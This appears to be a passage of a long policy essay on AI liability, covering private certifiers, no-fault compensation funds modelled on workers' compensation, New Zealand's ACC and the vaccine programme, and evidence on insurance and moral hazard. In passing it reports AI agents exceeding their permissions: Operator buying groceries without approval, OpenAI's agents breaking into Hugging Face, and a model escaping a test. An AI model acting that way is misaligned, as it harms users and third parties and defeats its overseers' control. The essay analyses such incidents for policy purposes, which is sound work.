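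The commission might also hesitate to use this power. Fathom told the California committee that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as certifiers, so one of them could easily cover several of the largest developers. Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was meant to prevent, though the IVO might get a chance to fix the problem first. But the bill's presumption depends on whether the model was verified when the injury happened, so revoking the licence afterwards wouldn't help the people already injured.

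Weil adds that the reason for using private certifiers was that officials lack expertise, yet officials would need much of that expertise to reliably catch lenient certifiers. This is a serious objection, though it may be easier to spot a careless audit than to write a good standard from scratch. Officials could, for instance, repeat a sample of each IVO's tests.

Changing how certifiers get paid might do more. California's new law lets an IVO charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. That prevents a developer from paying for a pass, though the IVO may still want to be hired again next year. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic that the government fund evaluators or that developers pay into a common pool. If officials also decided which evaluator assessed which developer, leniency would no longer bring an evaluator more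 business.

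## The case for no-fault compensation first

A certification shield can leave an injured person with nobody to sue. No-fault compensation often restricts lawsuits too, but in return it pays the injured person whether or not anyone was careless. Its supporters point out that somebody who can't work after an accident needs money within weeks, while a court may take years to decide who was at fault.

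Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, give a legal reason for treating AI this way. They argue that strict liability, like negligence, is limited to foreseeable harm, since both assume that someone could recognise the danger and control it. But AI systems can fail in ways that no person would. In one experiment the paper describes, changes too small for people to see led an image classifier to label a school bus an ostrich. If nobody could have foreseen a failure, the victim may have no claim against anybody.

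This argument is weaker than it was in 2019. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and developers now know much more about how their models go wrong. A better reason for a fund is that, even under strict liability, it is hard to prove whose AI caused the harm.

### Three existing schemes

| | Workers' compensation (American states, from 1911) | New Zealand's accident scheme (1974) | US vaccine programme (1986) |
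|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Employers, mostly through insurance premiums | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | Vaccine makers, through a tax on each dose |
| Who may claim | Employees hurt by their work | Anyone who has an accidental injury in New Zealand | People hurt by any of 16 vaccines |
| What it pays | Medical care and part of lost wages, often two-thirds up to a cap | Treatment, rehabilitation and 80% of lost earnings up to a cap | Medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering |
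| Right to sue | Ends against the employer, with narrow exceptions | Ends, except for punitive damages | Survives, within limits, for people who reject the award |

Before workers' compensation, an injured American factory worker had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then, the worker could lose if a colleague had caused the accident, if the worker had been careless too, or if the danger was a known part of the job. Most injured workers got little, but a few won awards that employers couldn't predict. Under workers' compensation laws, employers agreed to pay for accidents that weren't their fault, and in return workers gave up the chance of full damages. Most states adopted these laws within about a decade.

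Workers' compensation already covers some harm from AI. A warehouse worker injured by an AI-controlled robot can claim from the employer's insurer without proving anything about the software. The system protects only the employer from lawsuits, so the worker may also be able to sue the robot's maker.

New Zealand extended the idea to nearly all accidental injuries after a 1967 royal commission led by the judge Owen Woodhouse. The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which runs the scheme, lists the 2026/27 rates in *Levy results*. Workers pay NZ$1.52 per NZ$100 of earnings for injuries outside work, employers pay an average of NZ$0.69 per NZ$100 for injuries at work, and vehicle owners pay an average of NZ$131.94 per vehicle. The government pays for people without jobs.

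ACC accepts more than two million claims a year in a country of little more than five million people, according to its *Injuries in New Zealand report released* (2026). In the National Party's *Turnaround Plan a win for injured New Zealanders*, the responsible minister said ACC spent NZ$4.4 billion on treatment and rehabilitation in 2025 and NZ$3.1 billion on weekly payments to people who couldn't work. According to a notice in the New Zealand Gazette, levies were below the expected cost of injuries, and the account for injuries outside work was in deficit in June 2024. Politicians set the levies, and they have an obvious reason to put off increases.

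The American vaccine programme is narrower. Congress created it out of fear that lawsuits would cause vaccine shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains the procedure. For any claim above $1,000, an injured person must go to the programme before suing a manufacturer. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the dose they should appear. If the injury matches the table, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it, though the government can try to prove another cause. Other claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the injury. A special master, who acts much like a judge, then decides the claim. The claimant can accept the award and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. If there is no decision after 240 days, the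 claimant can leave the programme and sue.

Removing the question of fault hasn't made these cases quick. A decision takes two to three years on average, largely because the two sides still argue about what caused the injury. By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 claims, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that helps run it. In the 2025 fiscal year, it spent about 45 cents on claimants' lawyers and legal costs for every dollar it paid to claimants, up from about 6 cents in 1995. Smaller claims are probably part of the reason, since the average award fell from about $616,000 to $138,000. The 45 cents is still less than the dollar or more that Shavell cites for ordinary liability, although it leaves out the government's own lawyers and the special masters.

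A no-fault fund can also compensate almost none of its claimants. A separate American programme covers COVID-19 vaccines and other emergency treatments, and it requires stronger evidence of causation. By June 2026 it had received 14,760 claims and compensated 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

### A missed tumour in court and under a fund

Suppose a hospital's AI system marks a patient's chest scan as clear, and the radiologist agrees. Eight months later, doctors find a lung cancer that was faintly visible on the scan. The delay costs the patient $200,000 in earnings and $100,000 in extra treatment.

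If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a patient's tumour, negligence law requires her to show that somebody was careless. The radiologist can answer that most colleagues would have missed such a faint mark. The hospital can say that it chose a system with a good record, and the developer can say that its system misses fewer tumours than radiologists do. All three could be right, because even a system that is better than people can miss some tumours.

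She also has to show that she would have avoided the loss if they had been careful. That takes medical experts, who can estimate how the cancer would have responded to earlier treatment, and perhaps software experts. Suppose a lawyer puts her chance of winning $300,000 at 25% and would keep a third of the award. The lawyer's expected fee is $25,000. If preparing the case costs $80,000, no lawyer who works for a share of the award will take it.

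A fund wouldn't have to decide who was careless, and it could use a table like the vaccine programme's. For example, it could presume that the delay caused the extra harm if the AI system marked the scan clear, a panel of doctors can see the tumour on it, and the diagnosis came within a year. If the fund covered her treatment and, like New Zealand's scheme, 80% of her lost earnings, she would get $260,000.

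A fund only for AI injuries would compensate a patient whose tumour was missed because of AI, but turn away one whose radiologist missed an identical tumour without using it. That seems unfair, and claimants would still have to prove that AI was involved, which is often the hard part. New Zealand's scheme avoids the problem because it covers injuries from medical treatment whatever software the hospital used. The case for a general accident scheme over a special AI fund gets stronger as AI's part in an injury becomes harder to detect.

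### Proposals for AI funds

Erdélyi and Erdélyi nevertheless propose funds they call AI guarantee schemes, modeled on the guarantee funds that repay savers if a bank fails. AI companies would pay in advance, and joining would be compulsory, to prevent adverse selection. Each sector, such as healthcare, would have its own fund, run by the agency that already regulates it. A claimant who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

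The two want these funds to fill gaps in liability law, not to replace it. They expect courts to need decades to work out consistent rules for AI, and a fund could pay people in the meantime. They draw on a plan by the legal scholar Tracy Pearl for victims of self-driving car crashes. Under that plan, buyers and sellers of the cars would pay a tax, and manufacturers that took part would have to share safety data and join programmes to improve their designs.

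Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, suggests starting with small pilots. Haykel is an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy. One pilot could cover AI agents that handle money. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on a grocery order of eggs without permission. A fund could repay unauthorised purchases above some minimum, probably one higher than $31.43. The fund would need access to the agent's logs, since some users would otherwise claim for purchases they had approved and then regretted.

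Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new technology under supervision with temporary exemptions from some laws. The case for public money seems unusually strong there, because a government that allows a risky test shares some responsibility for the results.

Somebody has to set the levies for these plans, and Haykel considers the lack of data on AI accidents a critical obstacle. He proposes a federal incident reporting programme, which suggests that reporting should come before a large fund. But a small fund could produce some of the data itself. In *Performance of the United States Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, Thompson, Orenstein and Hinman describe how staff noticed a rise in claims for shoulder injuries between 2006 and 2010. The cause was often an injection into the wrong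 part of the shoulder, which could happen with any injected vaccine. The government added the injury to the table in 2017. An AI fund might similarly receive claims from people who would never have sued, and its staff might spot a fault that no single hospital had seen often enough to recognise.

### Flat levies and carelessness

Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that a common fund can create moral hazard, as does Haykel. The problem is worst when every company pays the same rate.

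Suppose five developers have equal shares of the market for diagnostic systems, and each developer's systems cause $20 million of injuries a year. The fund pays out $100 million and charges each developer $20 million. One developer could halve the injuries its systems cause by spending $5 million. That would save the fund $10 million, but the saving would be split five ways, so the developer's levy would fall by only $2 million. It therefore doesn't take the precaution, and neither do the others. If all five had taken it, each would have paid $15 million in total instead of $20 million.

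A flat levy still makes the price of AI diagnosis include the average cost of the injuries, so hospitals won't use it where it isn't worth that cost. But the levy doesn't reward a developer for selling a safer system than its rivals.

The vaccine programme's levies originally varied with risk. Thompson and colleagues report that Congress set a tax of $4.56 on each dose of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but only $0.06 on the version without the whooping cough component, which scientists thought much safer. In 1997 Congress changed the tax to $0.75 for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the gap between the two vaccines fell from $4.50 to $0.75 a dose and no longer reflects the difference in risk.

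A flat levy gives manufacturers little incentive to make products safer. This is probably tolerable for vaccines, because the US Food and Drug Administration has to license each one before anyone can sell it. Some medical AI goes through a similar review, but most AI products don't. A fund with a flat levy would therefore need strong safety standards beside it, which makes it a poor choice for the first and only reform.

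### Risk-adjusted levies and recovery from careless firms

Supporters can reply that levies don't have to be flat. Erdélyi and Erdélyi strongly prefer levies that reflect each company's risk. In the example above, a developer that halved its injuries would cut such a levy by the full $10 million, so it would have good reason to spend the $5 million.

New Zealand already adjusts many of its levies for risk, according to the business ministry's *Consultation on 2025/26* (MBIE, 2024). Employers' rates depend on their industry and, for some, on their own claims record. Since July 2026 motorcycle levies have varied more closely with engine size, and riders who complete an advanced safety course get 25% off. But the adjustment is far from complete. Motorcycle owners used to pay 28% of the cost of motorcyclists' injuries, and their share will reach only 37% in July 2027. Other vehicle owners will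 cover most of the rest.

Engine size is easy to check, and an AI fund would need an equally clear measure. For diagnostic systems that read millions of scans, past claims and error rates in independent tests might be enough. They would reveal much less about a frontier model whose worst accident hasn't happened yet.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi want developers to pay in advance, partly because companies can least afford to pay after a disaster. Trout gives another reason, based on nuclear power. Since 1975, American operators have had to help cover one another's largest losses, but they pay only after an accident. They didn't set up an effective body to police each other until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

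A fund can also pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was careless. Haykel's model for this is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for damage when the polluter can't or won't, and pursues the polluter afterwards. Suppose a court would consider it careless to skip the $5 million precaution, and the AI fund could prove this for 40% of the $20 million of injuries. A developer that skipped it would expect to repay $8 million a year, so it would take the precaution even if its levy were flat.

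Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that recovery brings back the slow, expensive investigation of fault that a fund was meant to avoid. But the patient with the missed tumour would already have her money. The fund could also combine hundreds of claims about the same system, which would make $80,000 of expert work affordable. Unlike Hugging Face in its dealings with OpenAI, the fund would have no business relationship to protect. For this to work, claimants who accept an award must transfer their claims to the fund instead of giving them up.

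### Harms that fit badly

All three existing schemes pay for injuries to people, so none would have compensated Hugging Face. Haykel would include some business losses in an AI fund, but it is harder to set standard payments for those. A fund can estimate the cost of a broken leg from thousands of earlier cases, whereas the cost of four stolen code repositories depends on what was in them and who has them now.

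Disputes about causation can also overwhelm a fund. Thompson and colleagues describe how the vaccine programme received thousands of claims from 2003 onwards that vaccines had caused autism. The claims waited for years while special masters heard test cases, which the claimants lost. The programme cleared most of the backlog in 2011 and 2012. An AI fund could receive a similar number of claims that chatbots had caused mental illness. It might also face political pressure over which injuries its table lists. In January 2021 the US health secretary issued a rule removing shoulder injuries from the vaccine table, but the department later withdrew the rule.

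A mass catastrophe could empty the fund. The vaccine trust fund held about $3.8 billion after three decades of collecting taxes, so a single $10 billion AI accident would have exhausted it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought such a crisis was a "highly remote possibility" for AI, but that view is much harder to defend now. A fund could cap its total payments, but then victims would get less when the most people needed help.

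Diffuse social harm doesn't fit no-fault compensation at all. If AI-generated videos mislead voters, no individual voter can show a loss that a fund could measure, and paying each of them a few dollars wouldn't undo the effect on the election. A government could still tax developers for that kind of damage and spend the money on, say, local journalism, but it wouldn't be compensating claimants.

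## Whether insured drivers and employers have more accidents

Moral hazard is easy to illustrate with invented numbers but harder to measure. The best evidence comes from drivers and employers, because governments have required millions of them to buy insurance, starting at different times in different places, and have long counted deaths on the roads and at work.

Theory alone can't settle whether insurance makes drivers and employers more or less careful. The uninsured driver described earlier has $5,000 in savings and could cause a $500,000 injury. Suppose slowing down would cut the yearly chance of that injury from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. This would prevent $2,500 of expected harm a year but save the driver only $25, because the driver could never pay more than $5,000. With insurance at a fixed price, slowing down would save the driver nothing. But if the insurer can see how fast the driver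 goes and passes on 2% of its $2,500 saving as a lower premium, the driver saves $50, twice as much as without insurance.

More generally, full insurance gives someone a stronger financial reason to take care when

r × L > min(L, y)

Here L is the harm, y is what the person could pay without insurance, and r is the share of the insurer's saving that the customer gets back as a lower premium. In the example, 2% of $500,000 is $10,000, which is more than $5,000. The formula assumes that victims always claim. It also omits the driver's own risk of injury, which is a reason to slow down regardless of who pays.

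### Compulsory insurance and road deaths

The best-known study of the question is Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). It uses yearly figures from 1970 to 1998 for the 50 American states and the District of Columbia. Most states made liability insurance compulsory during that period, but in different years.

Cohen and Dehejia looked only at changes in insurance that the new laws had caused. People may buy more insurance where the roads are dangerous, so simply comparing places with many and few insured drivers would be misleading. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%. Each percentage-point fall in that share was associated with a 2% rise in traffic deaths. The result held when they accounted for how far people drove, so it doesn't seem to come only from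 insured people driving more.

If those figures are right, a typical compulsory insurance law should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the laws' effect on deaths directly, their main estimate was a slight fall, too small to distinguish from no change. They suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. That may well be true, but it doesn't fully reconcile the two results. The usual method divides a law's effect on deaths by its effect on uninsured driving, so extra care by these drivers should have lowered both estimates. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the figures on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. The estimate behind the 5% figure also stopped being statistically significant when Cohen and Dehejia used only the four years around each law, though this meant discarding two-thirds of the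 data.

There is some evidence that drivers took less care when the law pushed them into buying insurance, but little evidence that compulsory insurance increased road deaths overall.

The amount of cover may matter too. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher traffic death rates where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. It attributes this to some drivers having more cover than they would have chosen, which leaves them with less to lose from an accident. But those states may also have changed in other ways that affected death rates. The finding still fits Trout's view that moral hazard depends mainly on the size of the policy, which is a problem for his own proposal of a $2 billion minimum for frontier developers.

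### Why studies of no-fault motor insurance disagree

Under no-fault motor insurance, each driver's own insurer pays for that driver's injuries, and people can sue only when the injuries are serious or expensive enough. Sixteen American states had adopted it by 1975. A careless driver in those states had less reason to fear a lawsuit, so critics expected more crashes.

Researchers have argued about this for decades. In 1982 Elisabeth Landes found that no-fault insurance had increased traffic deaths. Four years later Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and got the opposite result. Three later studies cover longer periods or use better comparisons: David Loughran's *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (2001), written for the research organisation RAND; Cummins, Phillips and Weiss's *The Incentive Effects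 of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (2001); and a study by Cohen and Dehejia.

| Study | Years | Comparison | Deaths or fatal accidents under no-fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughran | 1967–89 | Accident trends around the adoption of no-fault by 16 states in 1971–76 | No evidence of a rise |
| Cummins and colleagues | 1982–94 | All states, allowing for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates chose no-fault | Significantly higher |
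| Cohen and Dehejia | 1970–98 | No-fault against compulsory insurance with ordinary lawsuits | About 6% higher |

One reason for the disagreement is that most no-fault states made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, so Loughran's comparison mostly measures the combined effect of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia wanted to isolate the effect of restricting lawsuits, which was possible in only a few states. Massachusetts and New York had compulsory insurance before they adopted no-fault, while Nevada and Georgia later dropped no-fault and kept compulsory insurance. The 6% estimate must depend heavily on states like these, whereas Loughran's result depends on the many states that switched to no-fault in the 1970s. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cohen and Dehejia still found a rise, though a smaller one, when they included all the states.

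The timing of that wave also makes it hard to study. The 1973 oil crisis raised fuel prices, and in 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Traffic deaths fell across the country, but probably by different amounts in rural and urban states. A study that begins in 1967 gives a better picture of each state before the switch than one that begins in 1970.

A 6% effect is also easy to miss. An average state in these data had about 1,000 traffic deaths a year, so 6% is 60 deaths. Chance alone moves such a total by about 30 in a typical year, and weather and fuel prices move it further. Loughran's failure to find a rise is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate shrank and became statistically insignificant when they looked only at the years close to each change. But they found more deaths in states that restricted lawsuits more tightly,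 as one would expect if the restrictions were the cause. A small rise seems more likely than none, but a better study could plausibly find none.

Insurance costs don't reliably show how often drivers crash. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, a 2010 review, found that premiums and claim costs had grown faster in no-fault states than elsewhere, mainly because of medical bills, although states had adopted no-fault to save money (Insurance Journal, 2010). But a driver who visits a chiropractor 20 times instead of five raises the cost of a crash without causing another one. An AI insurer that saw its claim costs rise would likewise need to know whether there were more accidents or just more expensive ones.

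### Quebec before and after it changed the price

In March 1978 Quebec replaced lawsuits over traffic injuries with a no-fault scheme run by a public insurer. This was a much bigger change than most American states made, because they still let people sue over serious injuries.

Brouillette (1984), in *L'assurance automobile au Québec*, reported a substantial fall in accidents in the scheme's early years. But the economist Rose Anne Devlin found that no-fault had increased deaths, and Gaudry, in *Measuring the Effects of the 1978 Quebec Automobile Insurance Act*, estimated that the reform had increased accidents that damaged only property. These findings can all be right, because roads were becoming safer throughout the rich world in those years and the reform could have kept accidents from falling further. That conclusion depends on a statistical model of what would have happened without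 the reform, which is hard to estimate because Quebec introduced penalty points for driving licences in the same year. The points should have made drivers more careful and could have hidden some of the harm from no-fault.

A later change gives cleaner evidence. The public insurer didn't charge bad drivers more at first, but in 1992 it began to base premiums on penalty points, without bringing back the right to sue. *Point-record incentives, asymmetric information and dynamic data* (Pinquet, Dionne and colleagues, 2007) found that this reduced traffic violations by 15%, though the police may also have changed how they enforced the rules. The new premiums probably prevented some crashes as well, because penalty points in one two-year period predict accidents in the next.

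This suggests that the price structure caused some of the carelessness under Quebec's scheme. A government that wants to pay victims quickly can restore some incentive for care without bringing back lawsuits.

According to *A Review of Recent Theoretical and Empirical Analyses of Asymmetric Information* (Dionne, Michaud and Pinquet, 2012), fines were on average more efficient at discouraging traffic violations in Quebec between 1985 and 1997 than the new points-based premiums or the threat of losing one's licence. The comparison treated all drivers as alike because the researchers had no data on their wealth, but the same fine may deter wealthy drivers less.

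The threat of losing their licence mainly affected drivers who were close to losing it. The limit was 12 points until 1990 and 15 afterwards, and drivers with more than seven points became safer as their points increased. Some reckless drivers ignore fines and premiums altogether, and Dionne and colleagues see suspending them mainly as a way to get them off the road. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a dangerous model would similarly take the model out of use if its developer didn't respond to financial incentives.

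### Premiums that rise after an accident

Private insurers use a similar method called experience rating, which bases the premium on the customer's own record of claims. In France, a driver's car insurance premium rises after an at-fault accident and falls after years without one.

This gives economists a way to test for moral hazard. A driver who has just had an accident pays a higher premium, and another accident would add more to it than the last one did. If money affects how people drive, that driver should now be more careful. But people who have had one accident tend to be worse drivers, so they have more accidents later anyway. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate the two effects.

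The French results are mixed. In 2003 Jaap Abbring, Pierre-André Chiappori and Jean Pinquet found no evidence of moral hazard. Dionne, Michaud and Dahchour later used French data from 1995 to 1997 that also recorded how much cover people chose. They found strong evidence of moral hazard among drivers with less than 15 years of experience, and none among those with more. Perhaps more experienced drivers have fixed habits or already take most of the care they can.

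Accidents seem to become more frequent when premiums depend less on risk. Some American states hold down premiums for dangerous drivers and charge safe drivers more to pay for it. Dionne and colleagues cite a 2010 study which found that claims were more frequent in states that regulated premiums. This may be partly because cheaper insurance puts more dangerous drivers on the road without making any one of them less careful, though the distinction matters little to the people they hit.

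### Drivers who accept monitoring

An insurer that can monitor its customers can judge their risk before they have an accident. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that offered new customers a small device for their cars, which recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking for up to six months. Customers got an average discount of about 5% for accepting it, and those with good driving scores paid less when they renewed.

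The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. Jin and Vasserman compared how each volunteer's claims changed after monitoring ended with how claims changed among drivers who had refused the device. Claims were 23% lower during the monitored period. Since most volunteers used the device for less than the full six months, this implies a reduction of about 30% for a driver who was monitored throughout. They found no such difference between the groups in later periods, when nobody was monitored.

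The monitored drivers were volunteers. Only 10–20% of new customers completed the programme, and someone who knows they brake too hard but can't stop doing it would probably refuse. Jin and Vasserman say the effect on the average driver is likely to be smaller. The study also compares insured drivers with and without monitoring, so it doesn't show whether monitored drivers were safer than they would have been without insurance.

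The improvement disappeared once the device was removed. Volunteers were still safer than other customers, but less safe than while the insurer was monitoring them. This is a warning for any scheme that relies on occasional inspections, since an AI developer audited once a year might be careful only around the time of the audit.

Monitoring also helped the insurer distinguish safer drivers from riskier ones. After it ended, the best-scoring fifth of volunteers had 60% fewer claims than drivers who had refused the device, while the worst-scoring fifth had 40% more. The insurer kept these scores from its competitors. Jin and Vasserman estimate that requiring insurers to publish the scores would reduce monitoring, because rivals could use them to take the safest customers. Abraham and Schwarcz raised the same problem about insurers' safety research, and it would also apply to anything an AI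 insurer learned by inspecting a developer.

### Factories, coal mines and workers' compensation

Workers' compensation changed the incentives of both employers and workers, because employers had to pay for more of the harm from workplace injuries and workers bore less of it.

Suppose an injury costs $1,000 in wages and treatment. Under negligence law, workers win often enough that the employer pays $200 on average, leaving the worker with $800. Under workers' compensation, the employer pays $600 and the worker $400. If the employer's premiums reflect its injuries, preventing one saves the employer three times as much as under negligence law, but saves the worker only half as much. Accidents may therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the employer or the worker is better placed to prevent them.

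James Chelius, an economist, studied deaths from machinery as American states replaced negligence law with workers' compensation in the early twentieth century. He found that death rates fell in states that made the change. This makes sense for machinery, because the factory owner chooses the machine, decides whether to fit a guard over the blades and can easily see whether workers have removed it. The main doubt is that some states were tightening their factory safety laws in the same years, and large companies were setting up their own safety departments, which could also explain the fall.

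Price Fishback found the opposite in coal mining over roughly the same period. States that adopted workers' compensation had higher rates of fatal accidents in their mines. Miners often worked in small, separate chambers, and a foreman might visit only briefly each day. Many were paid by the ton of coal, so they earned nothing for time spent propping up the roof. Each miner decided how much propping to do, and workers' compensation meant he had less to lose financially if the roof fell. An employer could have hired more foremen to check the props, but that was expensive in a mine with dozens of chambers. The finding is open to doubt because a single explosion can kill hundreds of miners, so a coal state's death rate varies widely from year to year for reasons unrelated to the law.

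Miners take small risks many times a week, such as skipping a prop, and slightly better compensation for a broken leg could change a few of those decisions. Fishback's result can therefore hold even if miners don't weigh compensation against the risk of being crushed.

By the 1980s every state had workers' compensation, so Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi compared states with more and less generous benefits. In a 1989 study they combined new federal records of deaths at work with a national survey of workers. They estimated that fatality rates would have been more than 20% higher without workers' compensation. No state in their data had benefits anywhere near zero, so this figure is a big extrapolation, and it is better evidence that workers' compensation reduced deaths than of how much it reduced them.

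Studies of less serious injuries tend to find more claims where benefits are higher, but much of the difference is probably in reporting. A worker with a sore back has more reason to claim, and to stay at home longer, when the payment is higher. Fatality rates are a better measure of safety because deaths can't be exaggerated, although they miss most injuries.

### Large employers and small ones

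Workers' compensation insurers also use experience rating, but mainly for larger employers. A company with 5,000 workers may have 100 injuries a year, enough for an insurer to notice if the number falls to 80. A bakery with six workers may have one injury in five years, mostly by chance. Its premium therefore depends largely on the average for bakeries, and buying a safer oven lowers it only slightly.

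If experience rating works, employers whose premiums depend more on their own records should have fewer injuries. A 2007 review of the research, led by the Canadian economist Emile Tompa, found moderate evidence that these employers do have fewer injuries. It found stronger evidence that injuries fall when inspectors penalize employers for violations. This fits the results for fines in Quebec and gives some support to putting safety standards first, as long as someone enforces them.

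The main weakness in this research is that employers can lower their premiums without preventing injuries. They may challenge doubtful claims, bring injured workers back early on light duties, or press workers not to report injuries. An insurer that looks only at claims can't easily tell a safe factory from one where workers are afraid to report injuries.

### New Zealand

New Zealand abolished most lawsuits over personal injury in 1974, but this provides little evidence about accidents because the law changed for the whole country at once, leaving no region that kept lawsuits to use as a comparison. In 1989, Ian McEwin addressed this by including Australian states and territories, some of which had also restricted lawsuits over road injuries. According to Cohen and Dehejia, he found that no-fault increased road deaths. But New Zealand's scheme started within months of the oil crisis, when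 the government had just lowered the speed limit to save fuel, so any estimate for that country depends on correctly accounting for petrol prices and slower driving.

The number of claims can't settle the question either, because a scheme that pays nearly everyone encourages people to report injuries that nobody would have counted before.

Dewees and Trebilcock (1992) reviewed the wider evidence in *The Efficacy of the Tort System and Its Alternatives* and doubted whether general social insurance could feasibly replace injury lawsuits if contributions ignored risk and benefits were generous. New Zealand has run a scheme close to this for half a century, so it is clearly feasible in one sense. We still don't know how many injuries the scheme has caused or prevented.

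### Which conditions hold for frontier developers

Insurance seems to have been associated with fewer accidents when premiums responded to people's behavior, losses were common enough to learn from, and the insurer or employer could see what was happening. It also helped if the person paying the premium could prevent the accident. Frontier AI developers meet some of these conditions much better than others.

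| | Drivers | Factory owners | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often losses happen | About one liability claim per driver every ten years, but millions of drivers | Many a year at a large employer | Small failures often, catastrophes perhaps never yet |
| Who can prevent them | Mostly the driver | Mostly the owner | The developer for escapes from tests, and partly its customers for misuse |
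| What an insurer can watch | Speed, braking and mileage | Machines, guards and injury records | Logs, test results and security, if the developer allows it |
| Who gets hurt | The driver as well as other people | Workers | Mostly strangers |
| Could they pay without insurance? | Often not | Often, for one injury | Yes, for all but very large losses |

In workers' compensation, big companies are the easiest to rate by experience because they have many injuries, not because they are wealthy. Frontier developers are also very big companies, but for catastrophes they are more like the bakery, with too few accidents to rate this way. If each of five developers has a 2% yearly chance of a major accident, an insurer covering all of them would need about 160 years of claims to tell with reasonable confidence that the risk was 2% and not 1%. By comparison, a million drivers like those in Jin and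 Vasserman's data make about 50,000 liability claims every six months.

Developers' ability to pay also changes the calculation at the start of this section. A driver with $5,000 has so little to lose that insurance can easily strengthen the incentive to be careful. A developer that can pay for a $10 billion accident already bears the whole loss, so the case for insuring it depends on it misjudging the risk.

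The developer in the earlier examples left out precaution A, which cost $50 million, because it underestimated the risk and expected A to save only $10 million a year. An insurer that knew the true risk would expect A to save it $100 million in claims. If the insurer passed on more than 10% of that saving through lower premiums, the developer would have a stronger incentive to buy A than it had without insurance. It would buy A only if the insurer passed on more than half. An insurer that charged every developer the same premium would pass on almost nothing, which would be worse than no insurance.

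Developers would also lack a reason that drivers have to be careful regardless of money, which is that a crash could injure or kill them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI was in physical danger. The company risked losing its reputation and some business, which matters, but an insured driver who runs a red light risks much more.

The question of who can prevent the accident looks more promising, at least for some kinds of accident. A developer controls its own test environment much as a factory owner controls a machine, so a premium that depended on containment would give an incentive to the people who can prevent the accident. Misuse is more like the coal mine, because thousands of customers make small decisions out of the developer's sight, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't watch them at all. Charging the developer would still encourage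 it to train safer models, but might do little to change how customers use them.

Quebec's premiums depended on traffic violations, which are much more common than crashes. An AI insurer could get around the shortage of accidents in a similar way, by charging more when a developer let an agent reach the internet without permission, ignored an alert from its monitoring tools or missed a deadline for fixing a security hole. An insurer using this measure would have recorded several violations by OpenAI before July 2026.

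This worked in Quebec for two reasons that don't yet apply to an AI insurer. First, researchers could check that drivers with more points went on to have more accidents, while nobody knows which of a developer's small failures predict a disaster. Second, the police recorded the violations. If the insurer had relied on drivers to report their own speeding, they would mostly have responded to the new premiums by keeping quiet, as some employers have under experience rating. The government was already writing the traffic rules and catching people who broke them, so the insurer didn't have to do either.

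## Whether insurers can see and price the risk from AI

Quebec's public insurer could charge bad drivers more because the police recorded their offences. Insurers have no such record for frontier AI developers.

The underwriter has to estimate the chance of a loss, p, and its size, L. Insurers also have staff and investors to pay, so they aim to spend only a share of their premiums, s, on claims. That gives a simple price:

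premium = p × L / s

Suppose a developer wants $300 million of cover for an accident that would use up the whole amount, and s is 50%. The premium should be $12 million if the accident has a 2% chance each year, and $1.2 million if the chance is 0.2%. The developer in the earlier examples mistook one of those chances for the other, and an outsider could easily do the same.

To reward precautions, the insurer also has to know how much each one lowers the probability of a loss. Before selling thousands of policies, it needs to know whether one event could trigger many of them at once.

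### What an underwriter can find out

Insurers can easily get some of the relevant facts. A developer can show its revenue and number of users, and court records show who is suing it. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, an AI insurance start-up, showing that the cumulative total of American lawsuits over generative AI grew nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. California's 2025 law also makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. If a model is open to the public, the insurer can hire experts to try to make it misbehave.

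It is much harder to learn what happens inside the company. Suppose OpenAI had applied for a policy on 1 July 2026, and the insurer had asked whether any of its models had escaped from a test. An honest employee might have answered no, because the staff on call had already decided that the June alert was no reason to stop the test. To find the problem, the insurer would have had to read the logs or talk to the right engineers.

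One of the models in that test was an unreleased research prototype, which an insurer could have tested only with OpenAI's permission. Government restrictions can make testing harder. CSIS mentions that the Trump administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If a restriction like that keeps a model from foreigners, an underwriter in London or Munich can't test it, even though European insurers back some of the main specialist AI policies. Governments and developers usually restrict a model because they think it is dangerous, so insurers may have the least information about the models considered most dangerous.

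### Berliner's nine criteria

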